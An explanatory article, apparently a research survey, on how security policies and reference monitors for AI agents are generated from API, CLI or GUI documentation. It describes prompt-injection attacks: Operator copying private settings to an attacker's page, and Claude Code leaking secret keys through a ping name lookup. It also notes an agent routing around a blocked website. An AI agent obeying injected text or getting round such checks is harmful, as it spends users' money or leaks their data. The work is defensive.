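# Generating security policies for GUI agents when applications have no machine-readable documentation

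## What is a security policy for an agent, and what does it need to know about an application?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software executes it, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. These actions can be as harmless as searching a mailbox or as consequential as making a payment. A security policy is a set of rules about what the agent may do and under what conditions. A component outside the model applies these rules before each action runs. Whoever writes the rules needs a description of what the application can do. Many applications come with a machine-readable one, but those that exist only as windows, buttons and menus for people usually don't.

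### API, CLI and GUI

Agents use applications through three kinds of interface. An application programming interface (API) provides named functions that other programs can call, and a command-line interface (CLI) provides named text commands. A graphical user interface (GUI) shows controls on a screen, and a GUI agent operates them roughly as a person would. The agent reads a screenshot or the accessibility tree (the structured list of controls, roles and labels that an application exposes to screen readers), then clicks, presses keys or scrolls.

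Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, illustrate the difference with the task of scheduling a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An API agent creates the event with a single call. A GUI agent opens the calendar in a browser, navigates the page, fills in the fields and clicks the save button. They say the GUI agent is slower and less reliable, because errors compound over many small steps and a page redesign can disrupt it.

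What the graphical route has going for it is reach. An API agent can call only the functions that a developer chose to publish, and Zhang and colleagues note that developers of mobile apps often restrict outside access to keep control of their own ecosystems. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, point to older applications that have neither an API nor a CLI. Nearly everything that people use has a screen, though. This makes for an awkward selection effect: the applications that leave an agent no choice but the GUI tend to be the ones whose developers never described their functions to outside programs. (The overlap is only partial. Google Calendar has a good API, and plenty of agents will click through it anyway.)

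### Why the limits have to come from outside the model

A language model can get a task wrong even when nobody interferes. The same request can produce different actions on different runs, and models sometimes act on information they have made up. These mistakes do little harm in a chat window, but Gong and colleagues list deleting data, transferring money and unlocking doors among the mistakes an agent cannot undo.

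Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text an agent reads leads it to follow instructions from someone other than its user. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. The user asks Operator to investigate an issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site where strangers can post issues on public projects. A link in the issue takes the agent to the attacker's page, where instructions send it to the settings page of another site where the user is logged in. The agent copies the user's private details from the settings page and pastes them into a text box on the attacker's page, which captures them immediately.

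The user could have done every step in that attack by hand. An agent that works inside the user's logged-in sessions holds more or less all of the user's permissions, whatever the task, so an attacker who steers the agent can use them too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this as a new case of an old problem, the "confused deputy", in which an intermediary uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

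It is less clear how often this happens outside demonstrations. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection at the top of its August 2026 list for language-model applications, as it had in both earlier versions, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. "Excessive agency", which covers systems with more power to act than they should have, came third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Christodorescu and colleagues collect eleven attacks on commercial and open tools, but ten of them come from the published work of one co-author, the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Such cases show that the attacks work on real products, but they can't be used to estimate how often attacks occur.

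Developers train models to resist injected text, but training gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a checker that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests; an attacker who can keep trying will look for the other 1%. This limitation motivates interest in rules that ordinary deterministic software enforces, even when injected text has changed the model's behaviour.

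### Least privilege, and the component that checks

The principle behind such rules is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

A conventional app's job is fairly stable, so a developer can declare the necessary permissions once, but an agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-sharing site, saying that the work is finished. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs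 to write anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this in its version of the principle, under which an agent's capabilities should match the minimum for its current task and change as the task does. Someone writes a static policy before the agent is in use, whereas a system generates a dynamic policy at run time for a particular task or action.

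A reference monitor applies the policy. It sits between the agent and whatever the agent operates, and it approves or refuses each request. Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply to it. Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every access. Fail-safe defaults, now usually called default-deny, mean that it refuses anything the policy does not explicitly permit. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for default-deny because its mistakes are easier to notice. When the monitor refuses a harmless action that someone forgot to permit, a user complains and someone fixes the rule. If the monitor instead allowed everything not forbidden, normal use might never reveal that someone had forgotten to forbid a harmful action.

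All of this is separate from checking who is asking. A login or an access token establishes identity, but Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent with a valid token can still lack authority for the specific action it is about to take.

A rule adapted from Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, will serve as the running example from here on: **an agent may place an order, but only up to $50.** In the format that Gong and colleagues use, a policy belongs to a function and consists of rules, each of which compares a current value with a constant or with another value. The function runs only if every rule holds. The example then comes to something like this:

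- function: place an order
- rule: order total ≤ 50

A monitor can evaluate that comparison in microseconds and will always get the same result from the same inputs. But it has to identify the action as an order and get the total from a source it can trust. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, lists tool definitions and the tools' effects among the things the application must supply correctly. It also acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

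### Listing, writing and recognising

Getting from an application to a working $50 limit takes three separate pieces of work, and it is easy to run them together.

**Listing** means finding out what the application can do. In a shopping application, orders can come from the checkout page, but they might also come from a one-click purchase button, a "buy again" link in the order history, or a subscription that renews every month. A limit that covers only the checkout page doesn't restrict orders made in these other ways.

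**Writing** a policy means deciding when each function may run. Even the toy rule leaves it unclear whether the $50 includes delivery, and whether it applies to each order or to the whole task. If it applies to each order, an agent could place ten $49 orders without breaking the rule. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such accumulated effects as one of the main gaps in existing authorisation systems.

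**Recognising** happens at run time, when the monitor has to work out which function the agent's next action would trigger. This is close to trivial for API and CLI agents because the call or command names the function, and Gong and colleagues describe the mapping there as direct. A GUI agent sends a click at a position on the screen, so the monitor has to work out what is at that position. Meng and colleagues observe that a rule permitting clicks only at (246, 1023) would be meaningless, since the same coordinates do different things depending on the site, its current state and the screen resolution. The semantic gap is the difference between the actions people have in mind when they set a rule, such as placing an order, and the actions the agent takes, such as clicking at a position.

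The three go wrong in different ways, which matters when judging a system that claims to do all of them. Suppose the list omits "buy again". Under default-deny, the monitor refuses that function, which annoys the user but loses no money. Now suppose the list is complete and the rule is right, but the monitor mistakes a click on "Place order" for a click on "Save for later". It applies the rule for saving, which permits the click, and a $400 order goes through. Default-deny does not prevent this. It is also harder to apply to a GUI, because a monitor that refused every click it could not identify might stop the agent from making any progress, so there will be pressure to let unidentified clicks pass.

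A rule can be wrong even when the action it covers has been listed and recognised correctly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for human approval before it ran many of the shell commands that could send data to unknown domains. It let `ping`, which tests whether another machine is reachable, run without asking. But before `ping` can contact a machine by name, the computer has to look the name up over the network. In another of the eleven cases that Christodorescu and colleagues collect, an injected prompt told the agent to read secret keys from a file and put them into the name, so that the lookup would send them out. The command was on the list and easy to identify, but the rule didn't account for its arguments or for the lookup, a side effect that few people think about.

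### What counts as machine-readable documentation

For security policies, machine-readable documentation means a description of an application's functions, parameters and effects that a program or language model can process one function at a time. It comes in several forms, and a screen falls short of each in a different way.

A **function signature** gives a function's name and its parameters with their types. For the shop it might read:

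`place_order(item_id: string, quantity: integer, max_total: number)`

An API call that charges a customer's saved card normally comes with a description saying so. Zhang and colleagues note that API agents routinely receive names, descriptions, parameters and schemas in their prompts. From these, a policy writer can see that there is an amount to limit and what type of value it is. On the screen, the same function may be a yellow button labelled "Continue". A person understands that a figure somewhere above it is the total, but nothing links that figure to the button.

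A **manual page** is the standard help text for a command. It describes what the command does and what each option changes, usually under conventional headings. Most of it is prose, so it is only loosely machine-readable by older standards, but a language model can process it one command at a time. It also covers options that are not currently in use. A screen, by contrast, shows only its current state, so it omits whatever is in a closed menu or on the next page, and a button's label seldom states the consequences of pressing it.

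A **list of permission scopes** divides an application's powers into parts that a user can grant or withhold. Android apps declare permissions, and many web services use OAuth scopes, which can let a user allow another program to read email but not send it. Scopes tend to be coarse. A scope for placing orders probably couldn't enforce the $50 limit, but it does show that a developer has identified ordering as something a user might want to refuse. A logged-in user's screen has no such divisions and offers whatever the account can do.

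Many such descriptions exist for APIs. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of describing tools to language models. A description can be wrong or out of date, and a malicious one can carry injected instructions, because the agent has to read it to learn how to use the tool. By contrast, Gong and colleagues observe that people learn what a graphical application does by using it, and that hardly anyone writes this knowledge down in a form a machine could use. They call generating a policy straightforward when such documentation exists.

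## How does documentation let a model write policies for APIs and command-line tools?

To write a policy from documentation, a language model needs a description of each function, some information about the user or the task, and usually a few example policies to imitate. It then writes rules in a format that ordinary software can check. Systems differ mainly in when they generate the policy. Conseca and Progent generate one for each request as it arrives, so the rules can fit the task closely. CSAgent, built by Gong and colleagues, generates the policies for an application before anyone uses it, which leaves time for a slower model and for human review.

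### Writing the policy when the request arrives

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built Conseca around an agent that manages files and email on a Linux machine. All of the agent's tools are shell commands, such as `send_email alice bob 'Hello' 'An Email'`. When a request comes in, a model receives it along with the tools' documentation, the example policies and whatever context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, that context includes usernames, email addresses and the names of files and folders. It excludes the text of incoming emails, because anyone could have planted an injection in them. For each command, the model decides whether the agent may run it during this task and what its arguments must look like, and it gives a reason in plain English.

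In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks the agent to fetch her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy forbids `delete_email` and permits `send_email` if the first argument contains "alice", the second matches a pattern for addresses at work.com, and the third contains "urgent". The command doesn't label its arguments, so the model has to learn from the documentation that the sender comes first, the recipient second and the subject third. Without this information, it could apply a rule to the wrong argument.

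The example also shows how a generated rule can look right but be too loose. The written reason limits recipients to people on the work email list, but the pattern accepts any address at work.com. The printed pattern also doesn't have to match through the end of the address, so it would accept a longer domain that begins with "work.com", which an attacker could set up. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing such patterns with simpler tests, such as whether an address ends in a given string. They rely on expert reviewers to check that the rules match the reasons.

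Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on a small set of 20 tasks and call their results preliminary. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy and 12.0 with Conseca, about the same as under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion (12.2). Under a fixed policy that blocked all changes, it completed none, since every task involved writing something. They tested security with only one planted email, which is too few to estimate an attack success rate. The email asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails, while Conseca blocked forwarding unless the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

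A model that writes policies without seeing untrusted text may lack information it needs. If a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model has to set the limits without knowing what the tasks are. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the policy change as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, subject to conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

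In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows a single call, a search for an email with the given sender and subject. The task in the email is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. Then one of the recent emails turns out to contain an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

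The first and last of these changes are hard to tell apart, since both would give the agent new powers because of text that arrived by email. Progent leaves that judgement to an approver, which can be a person or a preset rule, but it does identify reliably which changes need one. Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

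so that P already allowed every call that P′ allows. Any other change is an expansion. An SMT solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) looks, tool by tool, for arguments that P′ would accept and P would refuse. For a shop's `place_order` function, changing the limit from $50 to $40 is a narrowing. Changing it to $60 is an expansion, because the new policy would accept a $55 order and the old one wouldn't. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. The comparison depends on every tool having a fixed name and typed arguments, and Shi, He and colleagues say their method can't be applied to agents that click on a screen.

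Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data its tools return. With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful as before. Policies based on the request alone, with no later updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. The 1.0% figure assumes a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed that review. A hand-written policy that always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools gave the system some help.

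A simpler defence in the same test also had a model choose which tools a task needed, but ignored their arguments. It let more attacks through and interfered with more legitimate work, because it could only allow a tool completely or remove it. This is decent evidence that parameter documentation matters as well as the list of function names.

### Writing the policy before anyone uses the application

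CSAgent's policies come with the application, so every user gets the same ones. For APIs and command-line tools, the model works from function documentation. (For graphical applications, it starts from source code.) Gong and colleagues define the entry for a function as

`F = ⟨desc, sec_level, I, P⟩`

The first element is a plain-language description. The second is a risk level: *normal* functions are harmless, *conditional* functions are safe only in some circumstances, and *dangerous* functions need special handling such as the user's confirmation. `I` is a list of intents, meaning reasons why a user might want the function, with a fallback for requests that fit none of them. `P` assigns a policy to each intent. Each rule in a policy has three parts:

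`rule = ⟨ctx_id, constraint, guidance⟩`

Here `ctx_id` names the information to check, `constraint` is the comparison it must satisfy, and `guidance` is a hint that appears when the check fails. The main weakness of a static policy is that the same function may need different limits on different occasions, and intents are meant to make up for this.

Take a documented function for sending email:

`send_email(to: list, bcc: list, subject: string, body: string)`

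The model first reads the description and assigns a risk level. Sending email is one of Gong and colleagues' own examples of a conditional function, since it is harmless or harmful depending on who receives what. Next, the model predicts intents. Theirs for email are composing and sending a new message, sending an existing draft, and replying automatically. It then works out what has to be true under each intent. For a new message, the user must have specified the recipients and the content must be final. With illustrative names for the values, the result for that intent looks roughly like this:

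```
function:   send_email
desc:       sends a message from the user's account
sec_level:  conditional
intent:     compose_send

rule 1
  ctx_id:      recipients
  constraint:  recipients ⊆ addresses_named_by_user
  guidance:    send only to people the user has named

rule 2
  ctx_id:      body
  constraint:  body ≠ empty
  guidance:    finish the message before sending it
```

The policy also records where to find each value. The recipients come from the arguments of the call, and the permitted addresses come from the user's request. `recipients` has to cover `bcc` as well as `to`, or an injected instruction could send the attacker a hidden copy. A model might not think of `bcc` without seeing the call's signature in the documentation.

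When a request arrives, a second model selects the intents that apply and extracts from it the values that the rules need. Before each action, ordinary software checks the rules for that function and intent. An injected email can cause the agent to try to write to an attacker, but it can't add the attacker's address to the user's request. The model can still choose the wrong intent, but Gong and colleagues argue that this will usually cause a refusal, since the model chooses from a short fixed list. That seems plausible for intents with strict rules, but less so if one intent has a looser policy than the others.

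Rule 2 is weaker than the condition it stands for. Software can easily check that a message isn't empty, but whether it is "final" depends on the user's state of mind. The requirement that automatic replies contain no sensitive information is even harder to check.

### A formal language and a known set of actions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) offers a general explanation of why some of these rules are much easier to enforce than others. It argues that enforcement can be guaranteed only if the policy meets two conditions. The policy must be written in a formal language with precise semantics, so that the same rule and inputs always give the same answer. It must also refer to a well-defined set of actions, such as operating system calls or an API's endpoints (the named points at which a service accepts requests).

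An API meets the second condition because a developer has to name a function before another program can call it, and the service rejects calls to functions that don't exist. The list of what an agent can call is therefore complete, even if nobody compiled it with security in mind. Since the actions are already listed and can be recognised, only the policy remains to be written. Some functions are much broader than others, though. For example, `run_query(sql)` has a name and a typed argument, but may let the agent do almost anything to a database.

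A JSON file full of rules can make the first condition look easier to meet than it is. The recipient rule above is formal because it takes two lists and returns yes or no. The rule "must not contain sensitive information" can't be checked this way, because what counts as sensitive depends on who is writing to whom. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that formal policy languages cannot express rules of this kind. A model can still write a checkable version, perhaps a ban on bank details, but it will only approximate the original rule.

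There is also no guarantee that the translation is correct. The English requirement and the formal policy should agree about every action in every possible situation, but nobody can check this directly because the English is ambiguous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that existing systems generally have a model do the translation without validating the result. Deterministic enforcement software then applies the policy exactly as written, including any mistakes.

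### How CSAgent's policies performed

Gong and colleagues compared CSAgent with an agent that had no protection and with one that generated and checked a policy before every action. They used AgentDojo for API tools and AgentBench for shell commands.

| | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentBench: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.61% | 54.26% | no figure |
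| Policy generated before each action | 4.14% | 33.03% | 1.00% |
| CSAgent, first policies | 0% | 41.61% | 0.11% |
| CSAgent, refined policies | 0% | 54.23% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, both the run-time policies and CSAgent's first policies stopped most of the attacks that succeeded against the unprotected agent, but the agent completed fewer of its own tasks.

The last row needs a caveat because the refined policies were fitted to the benchmark's own tests. Gong and colleagues generated the first policies from the applications alone, with no access to the tests. To refine the AgentDojo policies, they gave a model the logs from both the ordinary tasks and the attacks, had it revise the rules, and ran the benchmark again, for an average of 7.25 rounds. Recovering nearly all of the lost performance this way shows that the policy format can express good rules for these tasks, but not how well the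 refined rules would work on other tasks or attacks. The paper's abstract reports a complete defence with a 5.42% loss of utility, which can only describe refined policies, because the first ones let through a few AgentBench attacks and reduced utility by 15.58% on average.

The loss was worst on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Without protection, 85.71% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 64.76% of its tasks while under attack. CSAgent's first policies stopped all the attacks but reduced task completion to 18.10%, and refining them raised it only to 38.10%. Many AgentDojo tasks depend on information the agent finds along the way, such as a bill or a to-do list. CSAgent does not take values for its rules from online sources, because attackers can write to them too. It therefore blocked the resulting actions and asked for confirmation, but the benchmark had no user to respond. Conseca has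 the same difficulty with the manager's email.

The AgentBench figures come from an easier test. Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that didn't match them and measured how many of those actions each system allowed. No attacker was adapting to the defence, and even the weaker system allowed only 1% of the mismatched actions.

These results don't show that writing policies in advance is safer than writing them at run time, because the two approaches also differed in other ways. Gong and colleagues credit much of CSAgent's advantage to the stronger reasoning model they could use ahead of time, and they built the run-time system themselves for the comparison. Progent also works at run time and reached 1.0% on AgentDojo, although with a different agent model and starting rate. The difference in speed is clearer. Checking each action against a newly generated policy roughly doubled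 the time taken on AgentDojo, whereas CSAgent added less than 5%.

### Why documented functions can still be hard

Even with good documentation, a model can write a poor policy. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty of language models makes it hard to guarantee correct and complete policies. The choice of model also matters. When Shi, He and colleagues had different models write Progent's policies, attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with every model but fell to 1% only with the best. If a developer finds a mistake in a static policy, they can correct it for every user at once. But a run-time generator writes a new policy for each request, so a mistake may affect a single user and go unnoticed.

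Shell commands raise a separate problem, because their manual pages describe them one at a time but a shell lets an agent combine them. The command `echo` prints text, so a policy writer reading its manual page would see little reason to restrict it. But `echo hello > accounts.txt` replaces the entire contents of a file, because the shell interprets `>` as an instruction to write the output there. A pipe, which feeds one command's output into another, can connect a command that reads private files to one that sends data over the network, even though each may be acceptable alone. The `ping` leak in Claude Code used a similar sequence to send a file of secret keys off the machine through a name lookup.

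Even a single command can do more than its name suggests. One of Tsai and Bagdasarian's sample rules restricts `rm`, which deletes files, to the folder for temporary files. Their agent can also use `find`, and the common Linux version has an option that deletes whatever it finds. A thorough model could learn this from the manual page, but no manual page could list everything an agent might do with `python`, which runs any program the agent writes. A command line therefore has a well-defined list of command names, but the list of possible effects is open-ended. CSAgent generated an average of 120 policies per application for AgentBench, against 13.25 for AgentDojo, which gives some idea of the extra work. A system could refuse pipes, redirection and general-purpose languages altogether, but the shell would lose much of its usefulness.

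Finally, the documentation may be wrong. The best evidence concerns tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93%. The paper counts a mismatch when a tool's function differs from the one described or when the tool has side effects that the description leaves out. In the paper's opening example, a weather tool also stores the cities a user asks about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

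Mismatches between a tool's description and its behavior affect a policy in different ways. Suppose a tool is described as "search local files by name". If the tool also uploads the search term, a policy that permits searching will permit the upload too. If the tool deletes the file instead, the same policy will permit deletion, labeled as searching. A description as vague as "process local files" doesn't identify a specific action for the model to restrict.

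The most common problem was overclaiming, where a tool does less than its description promises. Often this only makes a task fail, but it becomes dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. For the shop's function `place_order(item_id, quantity, max_total)`, a policy could enforce the $50 limit by requiring `max_total` to be 50 or less. If the shop's code ignores `max_total`, the agent can pass the check with a value of 50 and still place a $400 order.

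The 9.93% includes harmless exaggeration, so it isn't a rate of dangerous tools. A small share of servers accounts for most of the problems. A language model compared each pair twice, once with a prompt to check for consistency and once with a prompt to look for inconsistency, and then settled any disagreement. Its errors will have made the count too high or too low.

Two further studies show problems other than outright falsehood. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes 18 kinds of flaw in MCP descriptions, grouped under accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness, and uses them to label more than 10,000 servers. Even an accurate description can omit what a policy writer needs. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a classification of reported bugs, includes 16 cases in which developers registered tools incorrectly, for example with faulty names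 or parameter definitions. These bugs are probably less of a security risk than hidden side effects, because people tend to notice when an agent can't find or call a tool properly.

Some tool descriptions are deliberately misleading. The other benchmark that Shi, He and colleagues used, ASB, gives the agent malicious tools alongside legitimate ones. Progent reduced the attack success rate on ASB from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. The researchers doubt that even a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attack succeeded.

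Conseca's prototype treats tool documentation as a trusted input, as almost any generator that works from documentation must. A false description can therefore lead to a wrong policy even when no injected text reaches the generator. In an API, the error is easy to locate because every call includes the function's name. Once someone discovers that the description is wrong, one corrected rule will cover all later calls.

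## What is lost when the screen is the only specification?

A click doesn't carry the name of a function, and several other things are missing along with the name. Take an order for a desk lamp that costs $38 plus $6 for delivery, and suppose an agent can place it in three ways at the same imaginary shop. Through the API, it sends one call:

`place_order(item_id="lamp-20", quantity=1, max_total=50)`

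At a command line, it types one command:

`shop order lamp-20 --quantity 1 --max-total 50`

On the website, it sends something like this:

```
click (412, 310)
click (988, 540)
click (655, 402)
type  "1"
click (246, 1023)
```

Someone watching the screen would see the agent open the lamp's page, add the lamp to the cart, select the quantity box, enter a 1 and press a button marked "Continue". From the five lines alone, nobody could work out whether the last click spent $44 or opened a page asking for an address. The person who has to write the $50 rule has this to go on:

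| | API call | Shell command | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which function runs | `place_order`, in the call | `shop order`, in the command | No name, only a button marked "Continue" |
| The amount | `max_total`, declared as a number | `--max-total`, which the manual page defines as a dollar amount | "$44.00" somewhere on the page, among other prices |
| The effect | In the description: charges the saved card | In the manual page | Visible after the click, if at all |
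| Other ways to order | The other functions in the API | The other commands in the manual | Links and menus that nobody may have opened |
| Conditions | Listed errors, such as "no card on file" | Listed errors | A greyed-out button, or a message after the click |
| Undoing it | `cancel_order`, if the shop has one | `shop cancel`, likewise | A link that may appear only once the order exists |
| Changes | A new version number | A new version number | The page looks different, or it doesn't |
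| Who wrote the text | The shop's developers | The shop's developers | The shop, its sellers, reviewers and advertisers |

The first two columns assume good documentation, which even APIs don't always have. The last column still has entries because most of the facts are somewhere in the shop's pages. But they are scattered over several screens, some appear too late, and the designers wrote them for people who already know how shops work.

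### What the policy writer can't see

The most basic loss is a **complete list of the application's functions**, including those the current user has never tried. A screen doesn't show functions that are in closed menus, on later pages, or reached by a right click or keyboard shortcut. Other functions appear only under certain conditions. A "Buy again" link might appear only for customers with past orders, so a developer exploring the shop from a new test account would never see it. The developer also can't tell how much they have missed. An API's developer can count its endpoints and check that each one has a rule, but someone who has found 60 functions by clicking around has no total to compare that with. Automated exploration tools don't solve this. Gong and colleagues report that such tools often get caught in loops, or face more states than they can visit, before they have covered an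 app.

An incomplete list of functions mainly affects rule writing, since a default-deny monitor can still refuse an action that has no rule. But if the monitor matches each click to the most similar entry on its list, it will mistake an unlisted function for a listed one, so recognition suffers too.

A function's **effects** are everything it changes, whether or not the user can see it. Pressing "Continue" may charge a card on the shop's server. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar may send an email to every guest. Effects that come later are especially hard to find. Suppose the shop's checkout page has dozens of controls, including a small box, already ticked, for monthly delivery. The total on the page is $44, so the $50 rule allows the order, but the user has signed up to pay $528 a year. An API would need some way to request repeat deliveries, probably a parameter, and a policy writer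 who saw it would have a reason to ask what it did.

Watching the screen afterwards doesn't always help. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system for operating computers through their accessibility data, notes that some applications give no reliable feedback after an action. Like the missing list, missing information about effects does the most harm when someone writes the rules, because nobody can limit a consequence they don't know about. It also makes actions harder to recognize, because the same click on "Continue" makes a single purchase when the box is empty and starts a subscription when it is ticked.

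**Preconditions** are what must be true before a function can run, or before it will do what the user expects. API documentation often presents them as a list of errors. A GUI tends to build them into the controls, by greying out a button or leaving an item off a menu. Losing the documented list is probably the mildest loss, because the application still enforces the conditions, and an agent that clicks a greyed-out button has no effect.

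The screen can omit conditions that the designers left to the user to check. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) points out that web security relies on a human behind each action. Browsers restrict pop-ups until the user has done something on the page, ask the user before a site can use the camera, and display the site's address so that the user can check it. Shops rely on the user too. A checkout page may fill in the last delivery address because the buyer will presumably check it, but that address may belong to a cousin who was sent a present. Nothing on the page identifies a correct address as a condition, so a policy writer has little reason to turn it into a rule. The monitor can then correctly identify that the agent is placing an order and still allow it to go to the wrong address.

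**Reversibility** covers whether the user can undo an action, for how long, and with how much effort or money. Policy writers need this to decide which functions require confirmation, and it would help them separate *conditional* functions from *dangerous* ones in CSAgent's scheme. A button labelled "Delete" could move a file to a bin that keeps it for 30 days, or remove it at once from everyone's copy of a shared folder. Often the application offers an "Undo" link only after the action, and only for a few seconds. Finding out whether a function is reversible may therefore require running it, at the risk of making a change that can't be undone.

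A function signature also doesn't settle whether an action can be undone. A `cancel_order` function in an API is a good hint, but the cancellation deadline may appear only in the shop's terms of sale. So the screen's disadvantage relative to documentation is smaller for reversibility than for effects. This gap affects only the writing of the policy, because a monitor can recognise an order without knowing whether the shop accepts cancellations.

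### What the monitor can't read from the click

In an API call, a **typed parameter** is a named value of a declared kind, sent with the function's name. The monitor can read `max_total=50` when it has to decide. On the website, the agent chose the lamp on one page and typed the quantity on another, and the shop calculated the delivery charge on a third. The final click contains none of these values. If the agent types a "0" after the "1" and then clicks, it orders ten lamps for $380 plus delivery, but none of these actions looks dangerous on its own.

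A monitor could reconstruct the total from everything the agent has done, or it could read the total from the page. Reading it can be difficult because a real checkout page may also show a subtotal, a delivery charge, a discount and the prices of several suggested products. For example, a shop may offer to split a $180 order into four payments of $45. If the monitor picks the most prominent figure, it may compare $45 with a $50 spending limit and allow the order.

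Timing causes further trouble. Meng and colleagues found that Amazon's cart total appears only in the page, and that the browser discards the checkout page before it sends the order. A monitor has to remember the figure from earlier, and the figure may be out of date. If the agent raises the quantity and presses the button before the page has recalculated the total, the check uses the old amount. (Amazon disables the button until the new total appears, but other shops may not.)

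Losing parameters makes it harder both to write a policy and to recognize the actions it covers. The policy writer doesn't learn that an amount exists, whether it includes delivery, or what currency it is in. Even if the writer finds this out, the monitor can't get the value from the action.

A click also gives a function no **stable identity**, meaning a name that always refers to that function and no other. Suppose the shop uses three buttons marked "Continue", in the same position on successive pages. The first leads from the cart to the address form, the second leads from the address form to the payment details, and the third places the order. A rule about buttons marked "Continue" has to allow all three or refuse all three. Elsewhere in the shop, the button that places an order may be labeled "Buy now" or "Pay $44.00", so a single function can also have several names. This is mostly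 a problem for recognition, but it also makes policies harder to write, because the writer has no fixed name for the function a rule should cover.

### The semantic gap

A little notation makes it easier to see why rules about clicks fail. In an API, the action determines which function runs. If *a* is the action and *g* the function, then

g = f(a).

On a screen, the result also depends on the state *s*, which includes the page, the scroll position, the size of the window, the contents of the cart and the account that is logged in:

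g = f(s, a).

The semantic gap arises because people want rules about *g*, but a GUI agent produces only *a*. Meng and colleagues give two arguments against writing the rules about *a* instead.

A rule about a screen position covers whatever a click there does in any state. Suppose a policy forbids clicks at (246, 1023), where the shop has its order button. The agent can't buy the lamp, but it also can't dismiss a cookie notice whose "OK" button is in the same place. If the user then widens the window, the order button moves and the rule no longer covers it. Replacing the coordinates with the label "Continue" makes the rule more robust to changes in window size, but what the label means still depends on the state.

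The second argument is that an agent can usually reach the same state through many different sequences of actions, so blocking one of them achieves little. In a preliminary test, Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to a particular website, and it found another ordinary route there on its own. An agent that does this need not be trying to evade anything, because designers give people several ways to get to most things, and an agent that finds one closed will try the next. Nobody could list all the routes in advance, if only because the agent can always visit an unrelated page and come back.

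This second argument is strongest against rules about navigation. Every route to a purchase ends in an action that places the order, so a monitor could ignore how the agent got there if it recognised all of those final actions in every state. They include "Buy now" on a product page and the third "Continue" at checkout. Recognising them all requires the complete list and the stable identities that the screen doesn't provide.

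A policy could instead permit only one approved sequence of clicks. That would block the unlisted routes, but it would also reduce the agent to a recorded macro, which stops working when a pop-up appears or the shop rearranges a page. People use GUI agents largely because they can handle such changes.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the gap to missing layers. A conventional computer has several layers, each with its own vocabulary for rules. The operating system controls which files a browser may write to, and the browser controls which cookies (small pieces of stored data, such as a login) it sends to which websites. The operating system couldn't make the second decision, because it has no information about what a cookie is for. An agent goes straight from a request such as "buy me a lamp" to a low-level action, with no layer in between where a rule could refer to "place an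 order". Any fix has to supply that layer, and ceLLMate, the system that Meng and colleagues built, looks for it in the network requests that clicks produce.

### Pages that change and pages with many authors

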